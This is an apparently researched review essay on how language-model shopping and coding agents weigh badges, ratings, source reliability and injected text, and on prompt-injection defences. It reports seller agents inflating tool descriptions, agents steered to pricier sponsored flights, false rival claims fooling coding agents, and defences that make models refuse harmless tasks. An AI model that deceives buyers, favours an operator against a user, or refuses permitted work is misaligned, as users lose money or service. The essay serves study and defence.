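When ratings and prices can differ (first column), the sentence sways GPT-5 much less than Claude Sonnet 4, though it affects them almost equally in the last column. Its effect in the first column is only a quarter of its last-column effect for GPT-5, but two-thirds for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and o3 behave roughly in line with Bayes' rule, using the sentence to settle near-ties and mostly setting it aside when they have better information. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the sentence, but only because it nearly always bought the first product it looked at.

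The rating was the main information GPT-5 and o3 had about the products. A higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 61.8 percentage points with GPT-5 and 77.6 with o3. Cherep and colleagues consider this excessive, because De Langhe and colleagues found that star ratings match expert tests poorly. But a rating that identifies the better product 57% of the time is still a good basis for choosing between two similar products when the agent has no better evidence.

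In a follow-up test with six models, small differences in price or rating clearly affected the agents' choices, but doubling one product's price or giving one a full extra rating point changed them only modestly. The agents seemed to respond to which product was cheaper or better rated, and much less to the size of the difference. An agent like that can't properly weigh a large price difference against a small difference in ratings.

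The ten sentences also differ in kind. The most effective one called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a website that reviews products, and the next was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". A free second item lowers the price per item, so an agent is right to respond to it if the user wants two. Other sentences offered free shipping or said that the product couldn't be returned. A careful buyer should consider these terms of sale, and averaging them with "best seller" makes the agents look easier to manipulate than they are. All ten sentences, including "best seller", had some effect when ratings and prices were equal.

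Thirty people faced the same choices as the agents in the original set, 50 each. A product's chance of being chosen rose by 9.9 percentage points when it had the added sentence, 9.4 when it had a lower price and 5 when it had a higher rating. Only the added sentence's effect was statistically significant. Averaged over all the cues, people's choices shifted by about 7 points and the models' by 13 to 31.

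This shows that agents differ from people, which matters to anyone who designs or regulates shops, but it doesn't show that people gave the cues the right weight. Shoppers who barely prefer the cheaper of two similar products are an odd standard for rational buying. They may have had their own tastes, whereas the agents were buying for someone who had expressed no preferences.

### When following a cue earns more points

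An experiment can measure over-reliance directly if every choice has a known payoff. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game that other researchers had already tested on people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each kind of prize. The player can see how many points each kind is worth, but usually has to give up two points to see how many of one kind a basket holds. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

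In some rounds, the game offered a default basket, always the one with the most prizes in total. This was a good suggestion, because a basket with many prizes tends to score well whatever each prize is worth. People chose the default in 88% of these rounds. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time.

| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
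| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |

Accepting the default every time was therefore a very good strategy, and the models that did so scored at least as well as people. GPT-4o Mini gained the most from having a default. Without one, it spent so many points uncovering numbers that it did worse than random choice.

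The same readiness hurt the models in rounds that began with a suggestion. The game picked a basket at random and revealed its highest number for free. The number was true, but it was the one that made the basket look best. People took 37% of these suggestions and scored about the same as without them. Every model took more, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku, and scored well below people. GPT-4o had matched people without suggestions, at about 171 points, but scored at least 12 points less with them.

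The people relied heavily on a helpful default and were choosier about suggestions that were little better than random. Most of the models accepted far too many of both to be judging their quality. The points they lost are stronger evidence of over-reliance than a high selection rate, because they measure the harm. The comparison isn't perfect, since the default and the suggestion also looked different on the screen. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only how often the default was the best basket.

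Another version of the game made it cheaper to uncover the numbers for one kind of prize. People used the discount much less when that prize wasn't worth investigating, but the models still tended to use it. The prizes' values were visible and gave the models enough information to recognize the discount as a distraction.

The game also shows how a page can be designed to help an agent. In one version, six numbers were visible from the start. When the researchers used a model of human decision-making to choose three of them, people averaged 174 points, compared with 163 when all six were chosen at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 176 and o3-Mini 180. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of people's games, changed their behaviour in other ways but did not remove their sensitivity to nudges.

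These models are old, and every figure in this section comes from a particular version. Halimeh and colleagues warn that companies update models without changing their names, so the size of an effect may change.

### What instructions from a principal change

A user's instructions can change how an agent treats cues, though not always as intended. Allouah and colleagues found that telling an agent to ignore position barely reduced the effect of position. Also telling it to prioritise price made it much more sensitive to price and reduced the advantage of products with the "Overall Pick" badge.

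In the experiment with added sentences, Cherep and colleagues gave six of the models a one-line description of the user. When they described the user as not trusting experts' recommendations, the sentence added below the product's title lost nearly all its effect. When they described the user as highly valuing those recommendations, the agents followed the added sentence almost every time and largely stopped considering price and ratings.

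These agents were right to follow the user's wishes, but they took them too far. Someone who values expert advice presumably still minds paying too much. The user's trust in experts also doesn't make an unverified claim on a shop's page more likely to be true. An agent that understood the request would look for experts whose advice it could check.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) concerns instructions from a different principal. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 language models on flight bookings, and all but eight favoured the sponsored flight more than half the time. That flight cost roughly twice as much as the alternative.

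*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which set out to replicate the study, explains that the business operating the assistant had gently steered it towards the sponsored flights. That business is a principal, so the models were following an instruction. The experiment tests what they do when that instruction conflicts with the user's interests, not whether they fall for advertisements on web pages. In the mock marketplace, where the "Sponsored" tag came from a shop with no authority over the agent, the tag made agents less likely to buy.

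Users can also influence how often an agent makes sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user might add to the conversation. The most effective one reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

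## Whether language models give reliable sources more weight

Most of these shopping experiments record only which product an agent chose, not how much a cue changed its confidence. Researchers can test this more directly by asking a model a question with a known answer, telling it a source's answer, asking again, and measuring how much the model's answer changes. A model that weighs sources sensibly should change its answer more when the source is reliable.

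### News sites and numerical questions

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials, using their Learn2Discern benchmark. The model first answered a numerical question, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. The researchers then told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Half of the 132 news sites had high reliability ratings and half had low ones, and both groups included popular and obscure sites.

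Let *P*₁ be the model's first answer, *P*₂ its second, *T* the truth and *C* the figure from the news site. The measures use two quantities:

$$\text{update} = |P_1 - P_2| \qquad \text{improvement} = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and how much closer the site's figure is to the truth than the model's first answer. Both range from −1 to 1, and a model would score about 0 if the quality being measured had no effect on its updates. A third measure, correct defense, is how often a model that starts with the right answer keeps it when given a wrong one.

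| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Across all the models, the size of the update correlated at about 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness, though both correlations are tiny.

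A low correlation could partly reflect the questions' different scales, since an answer in the billions can change by much more than a percentage can. The researchers therefore compared trials with the same question and multiplier. The models made the larger update for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of pairs, with ties counting as half. If a model always either adopts a site's figure or keeps its own, 51% means that it adopts the more reliable site's figure only 2 percentage points more often than the less reliable site's. The different scales therefore don't explain the low correlation.

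Claude 3.5 Sonnet's negative truth score may reflect agreeableness. If a model starts with the right answer and adopts any figure it is given, the most inaccurate figures will move it furthest. Across all trials, models that were wrong and changed their answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it.

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at recognising good figures, but no better at recognising good news sites. The same was generally true of other newer and larger models. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons better can judge whether a figure is plausible, but needs specific knowledge of a news site to judge it.

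The researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so a model that ignored the sites would have lost no accuracy in this test. A site's record in journalism may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on Haitian school statistics. Still, the models couldn't detect that the assignment was random, and 93% of 299 American chatbot users surveyed agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more when a source is more reliable.

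### Knowing which sources are good, and using it

A model could score badly because it misjudges the sites' reliability or because it assesses them well but doesn't use that assessment. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. These ratings correlated moderately well with the official ones, at 0.41. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.089 with the official ratings and 0.46 with the models' own.

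Both problems therefore contribute, since the models' ratings were only partly right and their updates only partly followed them. But 0.089 is about three times the score without the rating step, so the models apparently had some useful knowledge about the sites that they mostly didn't apply until the prompt made them write it down.

Language models may have learned a good deal about famous outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, screenshots of identical articles under eight different mastheads and asked whether each came from a credible, trustworthy news source. Changing only the masthead moved the log-odds of "yes" by almost 11, from the National Enquirer at the bottom to The New York Times at the top. The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings. The test used eight very well-known names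 and asked directly about the source, which may explain why the result looks inconsistent with Learn2Discern. A model can pass this test and still give the source no weight when it judges a claim.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four additions to the plain question.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | Improved two measures related to truth |
| Rate the source's reliability first, then update accordingly | Improved source discernment |
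| First decide whether the original answer was correct | Improved correct defense |
| Treat the task as Bayesian updating | Improved source discernment, but lowered truth discernment |

The Bayesian prompt made models change their answers too much and give up correct ones more often. It told them to treat their previous answer as a prior belief and to update more for more reliable sources. But it didn't mention how sure they were of that answer, which Bayes' rule also depends on. An agent with a similar instruction might abandon a conclusion it had carefully drawn from a printer's specifications because a fairly reliable website disagreed.

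A model might also reasonably discount "this site said" as hearsay, whatever the site. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that they had searched the web and verified that the site gave the figure, or presented the figure as a search result. Neither version detectably changed source discernment.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

News sites' reliability ratings show which source deserves more weight, but not how much more. Guo and colleagues told the models how accurate the source was, so they could use their formula, described earlier, to calculate exactly how much weight it deserved. They tested three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. To estimate how likely a model was to give each answer, they had it work through every question 200 to 500 times with and without a hint.

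The first hints said that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought the answer was, say, C. The models followed Bayes' rule in one respect, because a hint added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer whether the model had initially given it a 10% or 90% probability, and left the other answers' relative odds nearly unchanged.

However, the amounts were far too large. The dog's opinion added an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, about as much as a friend's. By the formula, a source would have to be right 79% of the time to justify Qwen's figure and 73% of the time to justify Gemma's. One of Qwen's chains of reasoning included the conclusion "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor's opinion added 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma.

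People seldom mention a dog's opinion on an exam question unless it matters, so a model might reasonably take the remark as a clue from the user. That justification is much weaker in the next test, where Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. The last two columns below show how accurate the predictor would have had to be to justify the average response.

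| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift in log-odds | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift | Accuracy that would justify Qwen's shift | Accuracy that would justify Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 81% | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 83% | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 86% | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 | 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 | 95% | 69% |

Raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen gave the excellent source about the right weight but badly overrated the others. Gemma treated every source as mediocre, giving too much weight to bad ones and too little to good ones.

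Both models could move away from an answer when the hint was explicitly against it. When a professor thought the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor that is right only 5% of the time also gives good reason to doubt its choice, but the models would have had to infer this.

The models even moved slightly towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by an average of 0.44 in each model. That shift would be appropriate for a source that is right 34% of the time, which is better than chance, but someone trying to mislead should be right less often than chance. The responses varied widely. In its written reasoning, a model sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction and sometimes rejected it because of the malicious intent.

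In another test, closer to an agent's work, Guo and colleagues put the hint inside a passage that looked like a page retrieved from a question-and-answer site. They added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced the effect of the professor's hint on Qwen from 3.67 to 1.71, and of the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. It worked about as well on Gemma, but neither model followed it fully, since a model that did would have shown no shift.

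These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the resources to run larger ones hundreds of times per question. Large commercial models may do much better with stated percentages, so the figures are a poor guide to how a leading shopping agent behaves.

### How rewards can create unearned trust

Guo and colleagues also show one way that training could produce this behaviour. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers each. Some prompts included a hint from one of two sources. The weak source's hints were random, so the correct shift was 0. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, so the correct shift was 1. After the first stage of training, the model had learned well how reliable each source was.

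In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source it came from, and penalised it for straying from its earlier behaviour on the same prompt. With a reward of *R* and a penalty weight of *β*, reward minus penalty is highest when the model adds *R*/*β* to the log-odds of the hinted answer. Here the reward was 1 and the weight was 0.6, so the best increase was about 1.67.

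The trained model's response to a hint is then

$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

*A* is the response before the rewards. *B* is how much the rewards change the answer to a prompt with the hint, and *C* is how much they change the answer to the same question without it. For the weak source, which is right 25% of the time, *A* is about 0. If *B* reached 1.67 and *C* stayed at 0, the model would treat that source as if it were right 64% of the time.

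In the experiment, *C* didn't stay at 0. The model's answers without hints drifted considerably, even though the second stage contained no prompts without hints, because the model uses the same parameters to answer both kinds of prompt. The weak source still ended up with substantial unearned influence. The rewards increased the model's trust in both sources, but the strong source kept more influence than the weak one.

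Something similar might happen to a commercial model if its training rewarded agreeing with suggestions in the prompt. The experiment can't show that this happened to Qwen or Gemma, whose training details Guo and colleagues didn't have. They also chose to analyse the stage of the small model's training whose curves looked like the language models', so the resemblance isn't independent evidence.

### Titles, institutions and repetition

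Bigger models do respond to obvious signs of expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematical, legal and medical exam questions. They added a line saying that someone thought a certain answer was right, and varied that person's level of expertise. On medical questions, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

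One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the questions in a medical exam correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 36 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The physician's wrong answers also made the model more confident in its mistakes.

Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias and treat it as a vulnerability. But a model that weighs sources correctly should also follow a physician more than a student, and it will then lose more accuracy when the physician is wrong. On these figures, DeepSeek-R1 gains from being given the physician's opinion as long as physicians are right more than about 48% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, its score rises from 54% to about 85%. The experiment shows that these models rank experts sensibly,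 but it doesn't show that they defer too much.

Mammen and colleagues found that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others. However, they read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without having it write anything first, so their result is only weak evidence of what reasoning models would conclude after working through the question.

In the exam questions, a model's answer can depend on what it already knows as well as on the endorsement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing people, buildings and products. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail. Both versions were equally plausible, so only the sources gave a reason to prefer one. The models preferred information with a source to information without one. Most preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals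 and social media users, and all tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models favored that user over a government agency. The second copy moved their preference by about 30 percentage points, although it contained no new evidence. Naming two different users above a single table did add a second supporter, but it moved the preference by only about 6 points. The models responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many people supported it. A maker's slogan copied onto five shops' pages would easily mislead a shopping agent with the same bias.

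Telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning a small Gemma model and also telling it to consider credibility. This removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition and kept most of the model's original preferences.

Researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer significantly contradicted its behavior. Developers therefore can't find out how an agent weighs sources just by asking it.

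### A record in plain view

None of these tests shows the model a source's past performance, but one part of *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) does. The prompt describes a fictional village where two people forecast the river level every week. It lists 20 weeks of forecasts and results, in which one person was right 18 times and the other 10 times. This is one of the more recent tests, and its six models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although developers have released newer models since.

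All six models gave a new river forecast a higher probability when it came from the better forecaster. If the forecast would otherwise have even odds, and the agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each forecaster's record, the two probabilities should differ by about 36 percentage points. The difference was close to that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (38 points) and Qwen3.5-27B (41), but much smaller for GPT-5 (19) and Llama 3.3 70B (16).

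The models then rated explanations of local events, such as whether goat pens were causing a fever. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers, so the gap should have shrunk considerably. It fell to 23 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18 in Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-5 it was 20, no smaller than for the river. When the villagers blamed spirits, the gap was under 6 points in every model, partly because the models rated such explanations as almost impossible no matter who offered them. So GPT-5 distinguished between subjects only when they were very different. A shopping agent that did the same might trust a seller's opinion of a printer because the seller's delivery dates had always been accurate.

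These results are much better than those for stated percentages or news sites. Larger models may explain some of the difference from Guo and colleagues' results, but size didn't help in Learn2Discern, where models had to remember a site's reputation. A list of past successes and failures may be easier to use than a percentage or a remembered reputation. If so, an agent could do better by looking up a source's record and writing it down before deciding how much to trust the source.

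The tests also differ in whether they can show that a model gave a source the wrong weight.

| What the researchers varied | Models | Is the right weight known? |
|---|---|---|
| Real news sites | 13, up to GPT-5 | Only which site deserves more |
| Stated accuracy | Two, with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Yes |
| Rank of an expert | 11, up to 32 billion parameters | No |
| Type of source, and repetition | 13, up to 72 billion parameters | Only that an exact repeat deserves none |
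| A visible 20-week record | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Approximately, for new forecasts |

### From facts to products

A source probably influences a model more on products than on exam questions, because the model often knows the answer to an exam question but may know nothing about a new printer. If a recommendation adds 2.4 to the log-odds, as the dog did for Qwen, it raises a probability of 1% to only 10%, but one of 50% to 92%. A model choosing between two suitable printers usually starts near 50% for each, so a weight that does little harm in an exam could decide many purchases.

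*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting the two kinds of test. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different named sources, including news stories, research papers and products from online shops. The retailer BestBuy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Models can therefore treat a shop as a specialist in one kind of product. The 97% doesn't show how much weight the models gave the name, because the paired items differed in little else.

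The models were less consistent about other signs of quality. Some preferred social media accounts with more followers, and others preferred accounts with fewer. Their reactions to a news outlet's age also depended on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard their preferences between sources mostly did not work.

Small models, at least, could well fail to use stated accuracy when shopping too, because an agent has to take the same step when it reads that a laboratory was right in 9 of 13 comparisons. The preference for popular sources probably carries over as well, which would favour well-known brands and shops. Results about which source is right apply less well to questions of taste. Schuster and colleagues deliberately left such questions out, and no source can give a correct answer about how much a user should mind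 noise.

The largest gap in these experiments is commercial interest. Apart from the malicious actor, the sources had no stated reason to mislead, whereas a shop usually earns money when a customer takes its advice. A model might rank a physician above a student and still fail to account for a seller profiting more from printer A than from printer B.

A direct test with products would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell an agent how often a shop's badge had gone to whichever of two printers did better in laboratory tests, and change only that figure. Raising it from 60% to 90% should raise the badge's contribution to the log-odds from 0.41 to 2.20. If the better printer is worth $30 more to the user, the largest premium the agent will pay for the badged one should rise from $6 to $24.

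## Should an agent ignore all outside recommendations?

Some of the models in these tests gave a dog's opinion about as much weight as a friend's. A developer who saw that might give up on teaching agents to weigh sources and instead tell them to ignore every badge, rating, default and vendor suggestion. There are four serious arguments for this policy of blanket distrust. Anyone can check whether an agent follows it, and sellers have no reason to fake cues that agents ignore. It also prevents thousands of copies of one model from being fooled by the same trick, and agents don't have to distinguish advice from attacks.

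### A rule that is easy to check

A developer can test whether an agent follows this rule by showing it the same page many times, with and without a badge. If the agent's choices change, it has broken the rule. If the agent is supposed to weigh cues instead, the tester can't tell whether the same change was a mistake without knowing how informative the badge is, which hardly anyone knows.

A rule to ignore all outside recommendations is hard to apply because it's unclear what the rule covers. A badge is a claim by an outsider, but so are a printer's price, its size, its page yield and the statement that it accepts other makers' cartridges. An agent that ignored all of these couldn't choose a printer, because it would have only its user's request and what it remembered from its training data, which outsiders also wrote.

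A narrower rule, under which the agent uses factual claims but ignores recommendations, would still admit false claims and would block an honest laboratory's "we recommend printer B". The rule works well for prices, since a shop has to honour its price at the checkout, but other facts are less safe. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) gave coding agents pairs of competing software packages. One package's description included a false statement about the other, for example that its developers had stopped working on it. The statement contained no recommendation or instruction, so the narrower rule would allow it. In the main test, the agent chose the package with the false statement in all 72 pairs. Other models ranged from never being misled to nearly always being misled, and 13 further agents were misled in 50.7% of decisions overall.

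### What ignoring a good cue costs

Suppose again that two printers cost the same, the better one is worth $30 more to the user, and the agent has no other evidence.

| What the agent uses | Chance of buying the better printer | Average gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $0 |
| A badge with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 60% | $3 |
| A laboratory with a ratio of 2 | 67% | $5 |
| The majority of three independent laboratories like that one | 74% | $7 |

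The rule does no harm when the agent already has evidence strong enough to outweigh the cue. It can do harm in close decisions, which are common in shopping. Three dollars is not much for one family, but a service that made a million such purchases would cost its users $3 million. Some outside advice is also far more valuable than a badge, such as a manufacturer's unsolicited recall notice telling owners to unplug an overheating printer.

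Louck and colleagues measured something close to this loss. When they deleted the whole description of any package that made a claim about a rival, two agents changed 12.7% and 21.0% of their choices on honest listings. When they deleted only the sentence about the rival, the agents changed 0.9% and 2.6%. The changed choices weren't necessarily worse, but the agents had clearly been using the rest of the description.

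### Sellers buy or fake whatever works

If agents follow badges, badges become worth buying. Suppose a genuine badge goes to the better of two printers 60% of the time and a bought one only 30% of the time. Following the badge is then better than choosing at random only while less than a third of badges are bought. Above a third, the printer with the badge is more likely to be the worse one. An agent that tracked the share of bought badges would trust badges less as buying spread, which would also make buying them less profitable. An agent that ignored badges from the start would remove the profit at once. This is an advantage of ignoring all outside recommendations, and it would be decisive if badges were the only way to influence an agent.

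In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market without badges. Ten real data-collection tools competed to answer 360 questions about products on Amazon, and ten others did the same for accounts on Instagram. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. Buyer agents saw only a short description of each tool, with no vendor names, prices or usage figures. Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the description every round and whose only objective was to get the tool selected more often.

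Nobody told the seller agents to exaggerate, but with all five models they promised more and more in their descriptions, including data that the tools usually failed to return. The buyers still did about as well as before with four of the models, but with the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other's wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buyers then chose largely by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on the Amazon questions, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on the Instagram questions.

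This is good evidence that sellers' agents will adapt, but it doesn't support a ban on recommendations. The sellers did the damage through factual descriptions, which the narrower rule allows. Usage figures or reviews might have helped the buyers. Remembering which tools had failed might also have helped, but every question started a new session.

Penalising one kind of label could make matters worse. Agents already tend to penalise products with a "Sponsored" tag. A larger penalty would give sellers more reason to spend advertising money on things that carry no tag, such as bought reviews or descriptions written to appeal to agents. Rewriting a description is easy. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a model did this with only a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the competing products' market shares. A tag at least shows that someone paid for the position. This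 shift in spending is a prediction from sellers' incentives, and experiments that assign tags at random can't test it.

### Many copies, one mistake

People tend to make different shopping mistakes, while copies of one agent are likely to make the same ones. Suppose a misleading sentence has a 1% chance of fooling a shopper, who then loses $30. Among a million people who judge separately, about 10,000 lose $30 each. Among a million identical agents, there is a 99% chance that none loses anything and a 1% chance that all of them do, for a total of $30 million. The expected total loss is $300,000 either way. But a seller can test 100 different sentences on a copy of the agent before publishing one. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

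Copies of the same model seem to make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents running on the same model. By the earlier formula for effective votes, ten such agents count as about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

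Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because the measure subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how one expects independent models to behave and which models and questions one includes.

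Ignoring all outside recommendations doesn't remove the danger, even if the danger is as large as it looks. A million agents that all ignore recall notices are also making the same mistake. When agents have too little information to tell products apart, they may fall back on shared habits, as Tang and colleagues' buyers did when they relied on list position. Outside evidence is one of the few things that can differ from one purchase to the next.

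A cheaper precaution is for the agent to vary its pick when the choice hardly matters. If an agent thinks printer B has a 52% chance of being better, tossing a coin instead of buying B costs its user 60 cents on average. Both printers also keep getting new buyers, so later shoppers can learn about each.

### Telling advice from attack

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can't identify hostile text by whether it changes the agent's behaviour, because legitimate evidence does that too and would be pointless to retrieve if it didn't.

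Louck and colleagues examined 12 published defences and found that none could separate their false statement from ordinary marketing. Some defences check where text came from, but this text came from a genuine publisher's own page. Others check whether the text influenced the decision too much, but product descriptions are supposed to influence the decision. A third group checks whether the action serves the user's goal, but the user had asked the agent to install a package. Labelling each description with its publisher's name didn't help. The agent repeated the label but still accepted the claim, and again chose wrongly in all 72 pairs.

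Honest and hostile passages are hard to tell apart, but an agent doesn't always need to do so. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a choice between using a suspicious passage and dropping it. Its rule is equivalent to the earlier threshold for following a cue, which compares the gain if the cue is right with the loss if it is wrong. If an honest badge is worth $3 and a false one costs $30, the agent should drop the badge when there is more than a 9% chance (3/33) that it is hostile. If acting on a hostile passage could cost $3,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. An agent that compares printers can therefore be right to consider a passage that an agent that moves money should drop.

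### How models learn to disobey outside text

Developers' main answer to prompt injection is already close to a blanket rule, though it covers instructions rather than recommendations. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer on which any program could run with full privileges. They proposed that the system's instructions should outrank the user's, which should outrank any in a tool's output. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user.

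*SecPO* (2026) describes how such training usually works. The prompt puts the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate sections. The developer plants simulated injections in the data and fine-tunes the model to follow only the trusted request. Meta SecAlign, a 2025 model of this kind, learned from pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of instruction priority and penalises serious violations more heavily.

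Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept finding new ways to make it break the ranking. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. A model can score well in such training by refusing everything, so they included harmless requests made to look forbidden, such as a question about a password labelled non-confidential in the prompt. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose on an outside test. However, the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

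They also state the ranking as a procedure in which the model starts with all possible responses and narrows them by each source's instructions, from the highest rank to the lowest, skipping any instruction that would leave none. Taken literally, this would make an agent follow a web page's instruction to add an ink subscription unless its user had forbidden it. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this by giving tool outputs no authority. Neither document's ranking covers how much to believe a statement that contains no instruction, such as "most popular".

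### What the defences do to harmless text

Over-defence means treating harmless text as an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test made of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Leading guard models, which screen text before the main model reads it, flagged some harmless sentences, apparently because of a single such word. Newer guards do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

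Training the main model can create similar shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Attacks tended to come late in the prompts it was trained on, so it had apparently learned to reject whatever came second.

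*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a Mistral model completed 50.5% of 97 agent tasks before training with SecAlign and 1% after it. Many failures came on the first step, before the agent had read anything from outside, so they reflect general damage to the model more than distrust of sources. Meta SecAlign completed 85.6%, almost the same as the undefended Llama model.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question about advice. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Every row of the table except the last gives results for GPT-4o.

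| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| ProtectAI, which filters suspicious text | 0% | 1% |
| PromptGuard2, another filter | 60% | 27% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which allows some changes of plan | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign, a separately trained Llama model | 55% | 9% |

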